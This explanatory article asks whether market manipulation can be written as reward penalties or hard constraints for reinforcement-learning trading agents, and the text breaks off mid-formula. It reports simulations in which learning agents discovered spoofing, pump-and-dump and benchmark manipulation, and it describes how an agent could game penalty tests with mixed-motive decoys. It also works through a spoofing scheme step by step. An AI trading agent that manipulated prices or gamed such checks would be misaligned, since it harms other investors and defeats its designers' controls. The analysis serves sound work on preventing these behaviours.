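# Whether market manipulation can be written as a reward penalty or hard constraint for trading agents

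## What a trading agent optimises and what market manipulation looks like

Market manipulation is conduct that misleads other investors about supply and demand, or that pushes a price away from where honest trading would have left it. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) quotes the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) definition, which covers deliberate interference with "the free forces of supply and demand" and wilful conduct that deceives investors by artificially affecting prices.

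A trading agent is a program that sends orders to an exchange without a person approving each one. Some developers build these agents with machine learning. They specify a number to maximise, usually profit or something close to it, and a training procedure searches for the behaviour that makes it largest. Some of the most profitable behaviour may be illegal, and a profit figure does not show which behaviour is illegal. The question is whether developers can build the prohibition into the agent's training as a penalty in that number, or as limits on what the agent may do.

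### The order book

Most large exchanges run on an order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders sorted by price. A trader adds to it with a limit order, which sets a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. A limit order to buy at 99.99 can trade at 99.99 or lower, and it rests in the book until a seller agrees. A market order sets only a quantity and trades at once against the best orders on the other side, at their prices. According to the SEC's guide for investors, *Types of Orders*, a market order guarantees a trade but no particular price, while a limit order fixes the worst price but may never trade.

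The highest resting buy price is the best bid and the lowest resting sell price is the best ask. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. A market maker keeps a buy order and a sell order in the book at the same time to earn the spread. For example, buying 1,000 shares at 99.99 and selling them at 100.00 earns 10 dollars. The danger is that the price falls while the market maker holds inventory, meaning shares it has bought but not yet sold, so it cancels and replaces its orders whenever the market moves.

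Any trader can cancel a limit order before it trades, and honest traders do so constantly, so a cancelled order alone is very weak evidence of manipulation. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) uses Nasdaq data for April 2023. When the two sides of the book in Apple shares were roughly equal, limit orders to buy arrived at about 770 shares a second (their arrival rate times their average size). Market orders to sell, which fill them, arrived at about 18 shares a second. Nearly all of the difference must have been cancelled.

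The book matters to manipulators because other traders read it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measure its tilt by the volume imbalance

$$\omega = \frac{V_b - V_a}{V_b + V_a},$$

where $V_b$ and $V_a$ are the numbers of shares on offer at the best bid and the best ask. They call the book buy-heavy when $\omega$ is above one third and sell-heavy when it is below minus one third. In Apple shares, market orders to buy arrived 0.525 times a second in a buy-heavy book and 0.060 times in a sell-heavy one. The orders in the buy-heavy book were smaller, but the total flow of buying was still nearly four times as large. Traders apparently take a crowd of buyers as a sign that the price will rise, and hurry to buy before it does. These figures concern the best prices only. For orders deeper in the book there is an observation by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which Wang and colleagues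 quote, that many participants look at the total number of bids and offers when they decide how to trade.

### Reward, penalty and constraint

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. For a trading agent, the state might contain the best bid and ask, the shares it holds and its own unfilled orders. The actions are to buy, sell, post a limit order, cancel or wait. The reward function, which calculates the reward, might count the dollars gained or lost each time the agent sells what it bought. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the aim of making the total reward over time as large as possible.

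The agent in Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, uses a common method called Q-learning, which estimates the worth of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the state $s'$ follows, and $V(s')$ is the value of that state. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. The second term matters most for manipulation, because an action that earns nothing now can still have a high value if it leads to a state in which the next sale pays well.

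A developer who wants to keep the agent from some kind of conduct has two basic tools. A penalty term is an amount subtracted from the reward when the agent does the unwanted thing:

$$r' = r - \lambda m,$$

where $m$ measures the unwanted conduct and $\lambda$ sets the charge for each unit of it. A hard constraint is a condition that the agent's conduct must satisfy whatever profit is lost, for example $m = 0$ at every step. Byrd gives an everyday instance of each from the literature on safe learning. A developer can subtract the variance of returns from a trading agent's reward to discourage risk, or can forbid a two-legged robot any movement that would carry its centre of gravity past the tipping point.

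An agent trained with a reward penalty will still manipulate the market when it can gain more than the penalty subtracts. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who faces this trade-off, weighing the gains from illegal orders against the expected fine and relying less on such orders as the fine rises. A hard constraint forbids whatever $m$ defines as manipulation, however profitable. If the definition is inaccurate, the constraint will also block some lawful trades and allow some unlawful ones without any penalty.

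### Five kinds of manipulation

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. For example, a trader who wants to sell places large buy orders. Other traders mistake these for real demand and raise their bids, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the buy orders. Wang and colleagues reproduce one alleged episode that lasted 0.6 seconds.

Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices, which makes the demand look as if it came from many traders.

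In wash trading, a trader trades with himself or an ally, so ownership does not really change. The trades still appear on the public record, making a quiet market look busy or a price look well supported.

Marking the close means trading near the end of the session to move the closing price. The trader may lose money on those last trades and still profit overall, because funds, loans and derivative contracts often take their value from that price.

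In a pump and dump, the manipulator buys, drives the price up and sells to the people who followed. The classic way to drive the price up is to spread false good news. Heavy buying alone can also work if enough other traders chase rising prices.

A measure based on cancellations would catch spoofing and layering, which rely on orders that the trader cancels before they execute, but it would miss wash trading and marking the close, which require actual trades.

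### A worked example

Suppose the best bid for a share is 99.99 and the best ask is 100.00. A trading agent buys 1,000 shares at 100.00. It then posts five buy orders of 2,000 shares each, at different prices below the best bid. Other traders see 10,000 shares of new demand, buy up what is for sale at the old prices and raise their own bids to 100.04. The agent sells its 1,000 shares at 100.04 and cancels the five orders. Leaving out fees, and assuming that the market would otherwise have stood still, the sums are these:

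| | With the five orders | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of 1,000 shares at 100.00 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Best bid at the time of sale | 100.04 | 99.99 |
| Sale of 1,000 shares | +100,040 | +99,990 |
| Result in dollars | +40 | −10 |

The five orders gain the agent 50 dollars, which comes from whoever bought at 100.04. If the best bid falls back to 99.99 once the orders disappear, that buyer would lose 50 dollars by reselling the shares at that price.

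The scheme is risky because a wave of selling might reach the five orders before the agent cancels them. The agent would then own another 10,000 shares, bought for almost a million dollars, and would lose 100 dollars on them for each further cent the price fell. Spoofers reduce this risk by placing their orders just behind the best price, so that other people's bids normally trade first.

Posting the five orders has an immediate reward of zero, but its Q-value is about 40 when $\gamma$ is close to one, because the next state has a best bid of 100.04. Selling at once has a Q-value of −10. An agent that has tried both often enough will post the orders, even if it has no concept of deception and no action called "spoof".

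A penalty has to be large enough to reverse that comparison, and the size needed depends on whether the agent already holds shares. Before it buys any, it can stay out of the market and earn zero, so a penalty above 40 dollars makes the scheme unprofitable. Once it holds the shares and has to sell them, the alternative to spoofing is a loss of 10 dollars, so the penalty must exceed 50 dollars. A flat penalty of 45 dollars would stop the agent from buying shares in order to spoof, but not from spoofing to sell shares it already holds.

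A hard constraint such as "never sell while your own buy orders are in the book" would forbid the sale at 100.04, but it would also forbid market making, which consists of having orders on both sides. Nor could a rule based only on order messages distinguish the agent from a trader who really wanted 10,000 more shares, then read some bad news, sold, and cancelled the buy orders, because both would have sent exactly the same messages.

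### Why the question arises

In several simulations, learning agents have found manipulative schemes by themselves. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020), a genetic algorithm, which creates new strategies from the most profitable old ones, arrived at a pump and dump in an artificial market. Byrd's profit-maximising learner arrived at spoofing. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), a learning trader moved a published reference price on which its other holdings depended. The agent in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) profited from the price changes that its own trades caused.

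Other well-known simulations do not belong on that list. Wang and colleagues programmed their spoofer by hand. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning, but according to Tsaknaki and colleagues the study supplied the manipulative actions ready-made, so it bears on when manipulation is profitable, not on whether a learner will discover it.

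In Mizuta's experiment, which rests on a single run of the model, the algorithm learned to pump and dump when its trades could move the price, but not when it trained on a backtest, a replay of prices that its orders could not change. An agent trained only on recorded prices is therefore fairly unlikely to learn this strategy during training. The risk arises when the agent trains in a simulated market that reacts to its orders, or when it continues learning in a real market.

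Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas study theoretically when a market maker's best available policy includes spoofing. In those cases, any algorithm good enough to find the best policy will spoof. The spoofing lies in the sequence of the market maker's actions, none of which is a spoof in itself. In every Nasdaq stock they examined, the best policy includes spoofing for some range of aversion to inventory, and that range shrinks as the spread narrows.

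Their market maker's objective already combines profit with a penalty on inventory. When that penalty is weaker, the market maker spoofs more often, because an accidental fill is penalised less. But the penalty also creates one of the model's two reasons for spoofing, which is to get rid of unwanted inventory faster. A term that the developer added for an unrelated purpose can therefore increase or decrease how much the agent manipulates.

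All this evidence comes from models in which the researchers decided how prices or other traders respond. The Nasdaq data make the assumed response to a lopsided order book plausible, but they mostly record responses to ordinary orders. Traders who suspect a spoofer may react less. The evidence is strong enough to take the problem seriously before an agent goes live, but it is weak evidence of how often real agents have learned to manipulate markets.

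### What the writer of a specification has to do

A designer who wants to write the prohibition into such an agent starts with the law, which combines false impressions, artificial prices and intent in ways that do not translate directly into a formula. The designer then has to estimate how much of the price of 100.04, and how much of the 40 dollars, is artificial. With that estimate, the designer can penalise the agent for its effect on prices or for its cancelled orders and messages, or ban sequences of actions that resemble known cases. The designer also has to choose how strict each measure is, using a penalty weight, a manipulation budget (an amount of measured manipulation that the agent is allowed on average) or an outright prohibition.

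Market makers and hedgers lawfully do many of the same things as manipulators, so the specification needs exemptions. After retraining, someone has to check what the agent does instead of its old strategy. Some manipulation will not be visible in one agent's orders on one exchange. The profit may arise in another market, the deception may be in statements written by a language model, or several algorithms may keep prices uncompetitive without any agreement. Whoever writes the specification then has to decide how much to fix in advance as rules and how much to leave for supervisors and courts to judge later.

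## Reading the law: false impression, artificial price and intent

American futures law has no definition of manipulation that a designer could copy into a reward function. Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein report in *Revolution in Manipulation Law* that no statute, regulation or case defined the word for the purposes of the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and swaps. While the CFTC was writing new rules in 2011, economists at the Brattle Group, a consultancy, proposed defining manipulation as unusual trading meant to alter one price in order to profit from other trades made at that price. The agency rejected the definition and continued to weigh all the facts and circumstances of each case. Legislators and courts do provide a set of elements that a regulator has to prove. For each element, the designer has to work out what an agent or the people training it could observe.

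### False or misleading signals

European law does have a definition, and on a first reading it suits a programmer well. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers any order, trade or other behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that secures a price "at an abnormal or artificial level", or is likely to. The consolidated text of December 2024 from the European Union (2024) attaches no state of mind to either of these. A test of knowledge appears only for spreading false information and for submitting false inputs to a benchmark, where the person must have known, or ought to have known, that the information was false. (A newer consolidation dates from June 2026, so a designer should check the wording against it.)

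The article's examples deal more directly with activity in the order book. One covers orders and cancellations, by algorithm or otherwise, that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders, or that create a misleading signal by starting or exacerbating a trend. According to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), such examples are included because trading is increasingly automated, and the list is not exhaustive.

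An agent can record its own messages and the state of the book before and after them. In the worked example, those records contain the five buy orders and the rise in the best bid that followed, but they do not show that the demand was false. Each order was a binding offer, and anyone could have sold to the agent while the order stood. Traders who commented on the CFTC's 2013 spoofing guidance argued that orders exposed to the risk of being filled should be exempt. The CFTC did not accept the argument and also refused to treat a partly filled order as automatically innocent.

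If the orders were real offers, the false impression must come from the difference between the demand other traders infer and the agent's willingness to buy, and no order message contains that willingness. So whether an impression is false, which seems to be a question about effects, depends on the agent's reasons. Reasons also matter to the defence in European law. A trader can escape the two general prohibitions by showing legitimate reasons and conformity with an officially accepted practice, but according to the recitals the authority may still find an infringement if it establishes an illegitimate reason behind the orders.

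American securities law makes purpose part of the prohibition. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading, or raises or depresses the price, "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, point out that virtually any trading strategy meets the first half of that description. Every purchase is an actual trade, and many purchases move the price, so the distinction between prohibited and lawful trading depends almost entirely on the purpose clause.

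Section 10(b) prohibits "any manipulative or deceptive device" that breaches the SEC's rules. The statute does not define "manipulative", and according to Fox and colleagues, the SEC's one attempt to define it in a rule refers back to section 9. They also cite decisions in which the Supreme Court read the word as requiring a misrepresentation, which makes it hard to tell a manipulative device from a deceptive one.

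Wash trading is easier to express in data. Section 9(a)(1) covers transactions with no change in beneficial ownership, meaning the same person enjoys the profits and bears the losses afterwards. A firm that runs several agents can compare the owners of the accounts on both sides of each trade. The statute still requires the purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance, so two of the firm's agents that trade with each other by accident have not necessarily broken it. The firm also can't use this comparison to detect trades with an outside ally who has secretly agreed to sell the shares back.

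### Ability, artificial price and causation

For price manipulation in futures and swaps, the CFTC applies a four-part test that grew out of earlier cases. It must show that:

1. the accused had the ability to influence market prices;
2. the accused specifically intended to create a price or price trend that does not reflect legitimate forces of supply and demand;
3. artificial prices existed;
4. the accused caused them.

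The ability to move prices is the easiest element to measure. The developer can estimate how far the price moves for each share or contract the agent buys. The estimate has to come from a market that responds to the agent's trades. A backtest won't work because its prices are already fixed, so an agent trained only on a backtest can't move prices until it goes live.

An artificial price must differ from the price that legitimate supply and demand would have produced. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues quote Frank Easterbrook, a judge and legal scholar, who objects that economists take demand as given, so no test can separate real demand from artificial demand. He would look for deceit instead. But Abrantes-Metz and colleagues also cite scholars who reply that some manipulators deceive nobody and dictate the price by gaining control of most of the supply. Article 12 lists this separately as manipulation.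 An agent's share of the available supply is easy to calculate, but determining whether the resulting price is artificial takes a separate estimate. Courts have sometimes inferred the answer from the conduct itself.

A developer can test causation in a simulator by running the same market twice, once with the five orders and once without them, while keeping every other trader's random choices identical. If the best bid reaches 100.04 with the orders and stays at 99.99 without them, the orders caused the 5-cent difference in that model. Whether the result would hold on a real exchange depends on how closely the simulated traders resemble real ones.

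Penalising the 5-cent price change would miss failed attempts, which the law also punishes. Under the older case law that the CFTC cites, attempted manipulation requires only an intent to affect the price and some overt act towards doing so. Suppose the agent posts its five orders and nobody reacts. It sells at 99.99, loses 10 dollars and cancels the orders. The measured effect on the price is zero, so the penalty is zero, although the agent did exactly what it did in the profitable episode. The EU also prohibits attempts, and its recitals mention one that fails because of faulty technology.

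A designer could code one American prohibition as a hard constraint almost word for word. Traders on a futures exchange may not buy above the lowest available offer or sell below the highest available bid, and the CFTC treats a breach as an offence whatever the trader intended. The constraint would achieve very little, because the CFTC does not apply the rule where an algorithm already matches orders at the best price, as electronic order books normally do.

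### The same orders with different purposes

The sequence of an agent's actions carries some information about its purpose. Byrd gives the example of a trader who buys at the market price, posts three buy orders below the best bid, sells at the market price and cancels the three orders. That looks like spoofing. The same eight actions do not look like spoofing in another order, where a buy order is posted and cancelled before the sale and the purchase comes near the end. But sequence cannot distinguish the agent in the worked example from the honest trader who cancels after bad news, so a court needs other evidence of purpose to tell them apart.

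In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the first criminal conviction under the spoofing statute. Michael Coscia had commissioned programs that placed a small order on one side of a futures market and large orders on the other. The programs cancelled the large orders after a short time, when they began to fill, or once the small order had traded. His lawyers compared this with ordinary orders that traders cancel under preset conditions. The court answered that honest traders cancel because something happens after they place an order, whereas Coscia never wanted the large orders to trade. It had unusually good evidence of this because the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would work like a decoy.

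The statute defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". The law firm Thompson Coburn argued in *Was that trader really 'spoofing'* (2016) that these words require an unqualified intention to cancel. That reading is hard to apply to learned policies. Taken literally, it would exempt almost every one, because a learned policy will nearly always leave the order to trade in some state. Coscia's programs also cancelled conditionally, but he was still convicted because the conditions were designed to prevent the large orders from trading.

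The CFTC considers a broader range of evidence, including the market context, the trader's pattern of activity and how often the orders fill. It treats a good-faith cancellation as lawful. However, a single episode is enough for an offence if the trader had the necessary intent. A measure that averages an agent's conduct over a month could therefore miss an offence that lasted less than a second.

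In *ATSI Communications v. Shaar Fund* (2007), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit acknowledged that in some cases only the trader's state of mind separates legitimate trading from manipulation. A company had accused investors of selling its shares short (selling borrowed shares) to depress the price. The investors held securities that converted into more shares as the price fell. The court upheld the dismissal of the claim because short selling is lawful even in large volumes and the company had not alleged enough beyond it.

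*SEC v. Lek Securities* concerned Avalon, a foreign firm that traded through a New York broker. The SEC accused Avalon of layering, and of buying and selling shares to move the prices of options on them. The share trades in the options scheme were genuine open-market transactions, which the defendants argued could not be manipulative. The judge let the case proceed in 2017, and a jury found Avalon liable in 2019.

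Courts have disagreed about whether purpose alone can make a genuine trade manipulative. In 2001, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit required a deceptive act beyond the trading itself in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*. The same year, in *Markowski v. SEC*, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit accepted that real bids and trades could be manipulative because of the reason for making them. In 2018, Fox and colleagues still described the federal circuits as sharply split on the question. For a developer who does not know which court might hear a case, the cautious assumption is that genuine trades can be illegal because of their purpose. Under that assumption, a filter that detects only fake orders would be too narrow.

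### Whose purpose counts when a program trades

Coscia's purpose was easy to find because he had told a programmer what he wanted. A developer who trains an agent to make a profit may have given no such instruction. In Mizuta's 2020 study, a genetic algorithm arrived at a pump and dump even though its builder had no manipulative purpose. Mizuta therefore concluded that regulators might need to require developers to prevent such systems from manipulating markets.

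If only the human purpose counts, perhaps nobody in Mizuta's experiment intended anything unlawful. Byrd similarly suggests, based on CFTC guidance that excludes reckless conduct from spoofing, that inadvertent spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation. That defence looks weaker if the developer saw in the training logs that the agent posted and cancelled decoy orders in simulation, and then connected it to an exchange. Such a developer knows what the agent is likely to do. A court could infer intent from that knowledge, but neither Coscia nor Lek involved a learning agent, and neither case settles the point.

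The answer also depends on the charge. The CFTC requires at least recklessness for fraud-based manipulation in futures under its Rule 180.1. It defines recklessness as conduct so far from ordinary care that it is very hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Recklessness is also enough for a charge of disrupting trading in the closing period. Price manipulation without fraud requires specific intent, and spoofing requires something beyond recklessness. Deploying an untested agent might therefore satisfy the mental element of one offence but not another, even if the agent sends the same orders.

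Knowledge about an agent may be scattered across a firm, with one employee training it, another noticing an odd pattern in a test, and a third deploying it. The CFTC notes that American courts disagree on whether one employee's conduct can be combined with another's state of mind to make the company liable, and it declined to rule the theory out. European law extends to people who develop software together with a trader, but the EU recital that mentions them refers to software written to facilitate abuse.

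However the courts resolve these questions, the designer's purpose is not useful as a training signal. It is the same for every order the agent sends, so a penalty based on it would be the same for spoofing and legitimate orders. The penalty has to depend on some property of the agent's own decision.

### Definitions of intent that a program can evaluate

An obvious place to look for intent is the agent's plan. Hal Ashton's 2022 paper *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* adapts legal categories of intent to algorithms. Roughly, an agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could foresee that its action would cause the result, and was aiming at it. It obliquely intends a result that it does not aim at but foresees as practically certain. Ulterior intent is the intent to carry out a further act later, as when a spoofer places an order intending to cancel it before it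 executes.

These definitions are easiest to apply to an agent that plans with an explicit model of the market, because an investigator can inspect the model and find a forecast that the best bid will rise to 100.04 after the orders go in. A Q-learner stores only a value for each action, and an investigator cannot tell from those values why posting the orders is worth more than selling at once. If the test examines the agent's plan, one agent could therefore pass while another that trades identically fails, and a developer could evade the test by choosing the less transparent method.

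A definition from research on causal models avoids this problem, because it concerns what the agent would do if circumstances were different. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a version in 2018, and Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed it for learning systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, from 2024. The idea is that an agent acts in order to bring about a result if, were that result guaranteed anyway, some other course of action would serve it just as well. In simplified form, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $U$ its total reward and $R$ a set of alternative policies. The agent intends to cause the outcomes $Y$ if

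$$\max_{\pi' \in R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\pi';\; Y \leftarrow Y_\pi)\,\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\pi)\,\big],$$

where $Y \leftarrow Y_\pi$ means that the outcomes take the values they would have had under $\pi$, whatever the alternative policy does. $Y$ must also be minimal, so that guaranteeing only some of these outcomes would not be enough.

The agent in the worked example holds 1,000 shares that it bought at 100.00. Suppose that accidental fills and message fees cost it an average of 2 dollars each time it posts the five orders. Its results in dollars are then:

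| Best bid at the time of sale | Post the five orders, then sell | Sell at once |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the orders | +38 | −10 |
| Guaranteed to be 100.04 | +38 | +40 |
| Guaranteed to stay at 99.99 | −12 | −10 |

With the higher bid guaranteed, selling at once is worth 40 dollars, which is at least as good as the 38 dollars from posting the orders first. By the definition of Ward and colleagues, the agent therefore posted the orders to raise the bid. If the honest trader who wants 10,000 more shares values the chance of buying them at 60 dollars, but only a bid of 100.04 is guaranteed, the guarantee does not replace that value and the trader still has a reason to post. Guaranteeing the purchases would replace it, so this trader intends to buy.

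The simpler test in the bottom row removes the effect on the price and checks whether the agent would still choose the same action. Here it would not, because posting now loses 12 dollars instead of 10. In *SEC v. Masri* (2007), a New York federal court adopted a similar standard for open-market trades, requiring the SEC to prove that the defendant would not have made the trade but for the manipulative intent. Mizuta's backtest is a crude version of this test, and the algorithm did not learn to pump and dump from it. The result is suggestive, although a pump and dump can hardly make money in a market that never reacts.

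The two tests give different results when the agent has mixed motives. Suppose accidental fills add 3 dollars on average instead of costing 2, so that posting the orders is now worth 43 dollars. If the bid is fixed at 99.99, posting loses 7 dollars and selling at once loses 10, so the agent would still post the orders and it passes the removal test. Yet 50 of the 53 dollars it gains over selling at once come from the higher bid. The agent still has intent under Ward and colleagues' definition, because selling at once becomes equally attractive only with both the higher bid and the profitable fills. An agent subject only to the removal test could learn to place its decoys where an occasional fill earns a few cents.

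But the stricter definition also covers lawful trading. A pension fund that wants 10,000 shares will usually buy them in small pieces so that sellers do not notice and raise their prices. If the price were guaranteed to stay low, one large order would work as well, so by the definition the fund intends to hold the price down. In a sense it does, but no regulator would object. The formula identifies an intention to affect the price, but does not distinguish this from an intention to create an *artificial* price, which is what specific intent means in the four-part test.

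The result also depends on the alternatives in $R$. If the designer lists only "keep the shares" and values that at zero, keeping them is still worth less than 38 dollars even with a guaranteed bid of 100.04, so the calculation no longer identifies an intention to raise the bid. Filling in the table also requires a model of how other traders respond. This is feasible in a simulator, but on a live exchange the agent never sees what the market would have done without its orders.

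Spoofing requires a specific mental element, the intent to cancel. How often an agent cancels is a poor guide to that intent, since honest traders also cancel most of their orders. A better indicator is whether the agent, when it posts an order, expects to be better or worse off if the order trades. A market maker expects to earn the spread from a fill, whereas the agent with the five decoys expects to be left with thousands of unwanted shares. This indicator is fairly close to the distinction in *Coscia*, but it too would miss the agent with mixed motives. It can also wrongly flag honest buy orders, since sellers are most eager to fill them just before the price falls.

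### From legal elements to measurable quantities

| Legal element | Nearest measurable quantity | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading signal | Volume on display that the agent's policy will probably cancel, and other traders' response to it | Whether the agent wanted the shares; most honest orders also end in cancellation |
| No change in beneficial ownership | Overlap between the owners on the two sides of a trade | Secret agreements with outsiders; the purpose of the trade |
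| Purpose of inducing others to trade | Part of the agent's gain that comes from other traders' reactions | The difference between misleading other traders and openly attracting them |
| Ability to influence prices | Expected price change for each share or contract traded | Influence through other markets or through statements |
| Artificial price | Actual price minus an estimate of the price under legitimate trading | Agreement on which supply and demand is legitimate |
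| Causation | Price difference between simulations with and without the agent's orders | Reactions of real traders that the simulator does not reproduce |
| Specific intent to create an artificial price | Whether another policy would do as well with the price effect guaranteed | The difference between artificial and ordinary effects on price |
| Intent to cancel before execution | Expected gain or loss to the agent, at posting, if the order trades | Mixed motives; orders that become unwelcome only after bad news |
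| Attempt | Value that the agent expected from moving the price | Any trace in the price itself when nobody reacts |

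## Measuring the artificial part of a price and of a profit

To penalise an agent for creating artificial prices, a designer has to measure how artificial they are. The measure could be the distortion of the price, in cents per share, or the part of the agent's profit that comes from the distortion, in dollars. Both require estimating an unobserved price, the one the market would have reached if the agent had behaved differently.

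### Choosing what to compare the price with

A price of this kind is called counterfactual. Let $P_t(\pi)$ be the price at time $t$ when the agent follows its policy $\pi$, and $P_t(b)$ the price at the same moment when it follows a baseline $b$, some other conduct that the designer has chosen for comparison. The distortion is

$$D_t = P_t(\pi) - P_t(b).$$

In the worked example, the five decoy orders produce a distortion of 5 cents.

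The simplest baseline assumes the trader placed no orders, but it penalises a lot of lawful trading. Fox and colleagues describe a trader who buys 10,000 shares of a company over ten days. Market makers can't tell whether he knows something, so they raise their quotes by 10 cents for every 1,000 shares he buys, and the best bid climbs from 10.00 to 11.00 dollars. He knows nothing about the company, but he correctly expects the market to react less to his sales than to his purchases. The quotes fall by only 5 cents for every 1,000 shares he sells, and he makes about 2,000 dollars. Without him the bid would have stayed near 10.00, so on this baseline he raised the price by a dollar.

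Suppose someone else buys the same shares on the same days because she has studied the company and thinks it is worth 11 dollars a share. The market makers see the same orders and respond in the same way, so her distortion is also a dollar. But if her analysis is right, she has made the price more accurate. Fox and colleagues consider this kind of informed trading socially desirable, because accurate share prices help direct capital to the best projects. An agent penalised for all the price movement it causes would learn to use good research less.

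A second possible baseline keeps the orders that the agent means to trade and removes the rest. The informed buyer's purchases would then appear in both versions of the market, so her distortion would be zero. Unfortunately, the uninformed buyer's distortion would also be zero, because those purchases were real too. The designer also needs a way to tell which orders the agent means to trade, such as checking whether the agent expected to be better off if they filled.

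The designer could instead compare the agent with an honest reference policy, for example one trained in a market where its orders do not affect prices. Such a policy would not buy 10,000 shares merely to push up the price. But it would need all the information that the agent has, or the comparison would penalize the agent for being better informed.

| Baseline | Agent with five decoys | Uninformed buyer | Informed buyer |
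|---|---|---|---|
| No orders | 5 cents | 1 dollar | 1 dollar |
| Only orders meant to trade | 5 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Honest policy with the same information | 5 cents | 1 dollar | 0, if that policy would buy as many shares |

The honest policy gives the best answers in this table, but only because the designer has already decided what an honest trader would do.

### Estimating the counterfactual price

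A simulator whose traders react to the agent can supply both prices, using the same paired runs as the test of causation. The designer records the difference in price whenever the agent trades. Running every episode twice roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The comparison also becomes noisier as the episode goes on, because removing one order can change who buys next, which changes later orders. Eventually the prices in a single pair of runs may differ by several cents in either direction, so the designer would need to average many pairs to estimate the typical effect.

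Replayed historical data can't supply the second price, because the recorded prices stay the same whatever the agent does. This makes the measured distortion zero for every policy and every baseline, so the developer can't use it to estimate how the agent would affect a real market.

What historical data can show is how prices usually move after orders of a certain kind. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, used this approach on Bitcoin and Ether trading at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Their model gives each past limit order a weight of

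$$v\,e^{-\beta t}\,e^{-\eta \delta},$$

where $v$ is the order's size, $t$ is the time since the trader posted it and $\delta$ is its distance from the current price. Recent, large and close orders therefore count most. The model adds up these weights on each side of the book for several values of $\beta$ and $\eta$, which control how fast the weight declines with time and distance. A small neural network takes these totals, together with similar totals for market orders and the bid-ask spread, and predicts a probability distribution for the price change over the next second. Fabre and Challet trained it on a million orders from December 2022.

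Fabre and Challet estimated the effect of a decoy by adding a hypothetical order to the inputs and comparing the new prediction with the old one. Large buy orders near the best bid raised the predicted price, and large sell orders near the best ask lowered it. The effect was strongest for orders of at least 50,000 dollars within a few basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the best price. Decoys placed just behind the best price can therefore still move it. They averaged only ten moments for each combination of order size and distance, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single value.

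They also calculate a spoofer's expected gain or loss, including the cost of reselling anything the decoy order bought by accident. By this calculation, 31 per cent of the large orders in their test period could have spoofed the market. This figure is based on the orders' potential effect on the price, so it includes orders from traders who did not intend to spoof. A penalty for every order of this kind would fall on many ordinary large orders.

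Such a prediction also differs somewhat from a counterfactual. Traders often post large buy orders because they have good reason to expect a price rise. A network trained on their orders learns that rises tend to follow, so it may attribute to the order a rise that would have happened anyway, and overestimate the distortion. It might underestimate the distortion from a strategy absent from the data, and a learning agent could well find such a strategy.

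### *CFTC v. Wilson* and the meaning of "artificial"

A perfect estimate of the distortion would prove only that the agent moved the price, which was not enough to establish manipulation in *CFTC v. Wilson*. The CFTC accused Donald Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, of manipulating an interest-rate futures contract with bids that raised its settlement price, the official price the exchange uses to value positions. Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for the defendants in November 2018 after a trial without a jury. Cleary Gottlieb's *District Court Issues Significant Decision on Market Manipulation Standard* (2018) explains that the CFTC had to prove that an artificial price existed and could not rely instead on an intent to affect the price.

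Nobody seriously disputed that Wilson had moved the price, and he admitted trying to, according to Goelman's *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*. Skadden's *Federal District Court Dismisses CFTC Price Manipulation Claims and Resets the Standard of Intent Debate* (2018) summarises the CFTC's theory as being that trading intended to influence a price is illegitimate in itself and that the resulting price is artificial by definition. The judge rejected this theory and, Goelman reports, called the CFTC's argument on artificiality "circular". A reward function that uses the no-orders baseline has a similar flaw, because it counts any price movement the agent causes as artificial.

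The CFTC compared the futures contract with ordinary interest-rate swaps, in which two parties exchange one stream of interest payments for another. The finance professor Craig Pirrong, quoted in Mondaq's *Finance Professor Analyzes Court Ruling in CFTC Market Manipulation Case*, objected that the futures contract gave one side an advantage that should have made its yield different from a swap's. *Failure to show artificial price dooms* (2018), a legal commentary, reports that the court found the contract's fair price to be above DRW's bids. If so, the bids moved the settlement price closer to the fair price.

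Suppose a contract is really worth $105, a regulator's comparison puts its value at $100, and a trader's bids raise the price from $100 to $103. The regulator would measure a distortion of $3, even though the trader has reduced the pricing error from $5 to $2.

This suggests penalising only movements away from fair value:

$$E_t = \left|P_t(\pi) - V_t\right| - \left|P_t(b) - V_t\right|,$$

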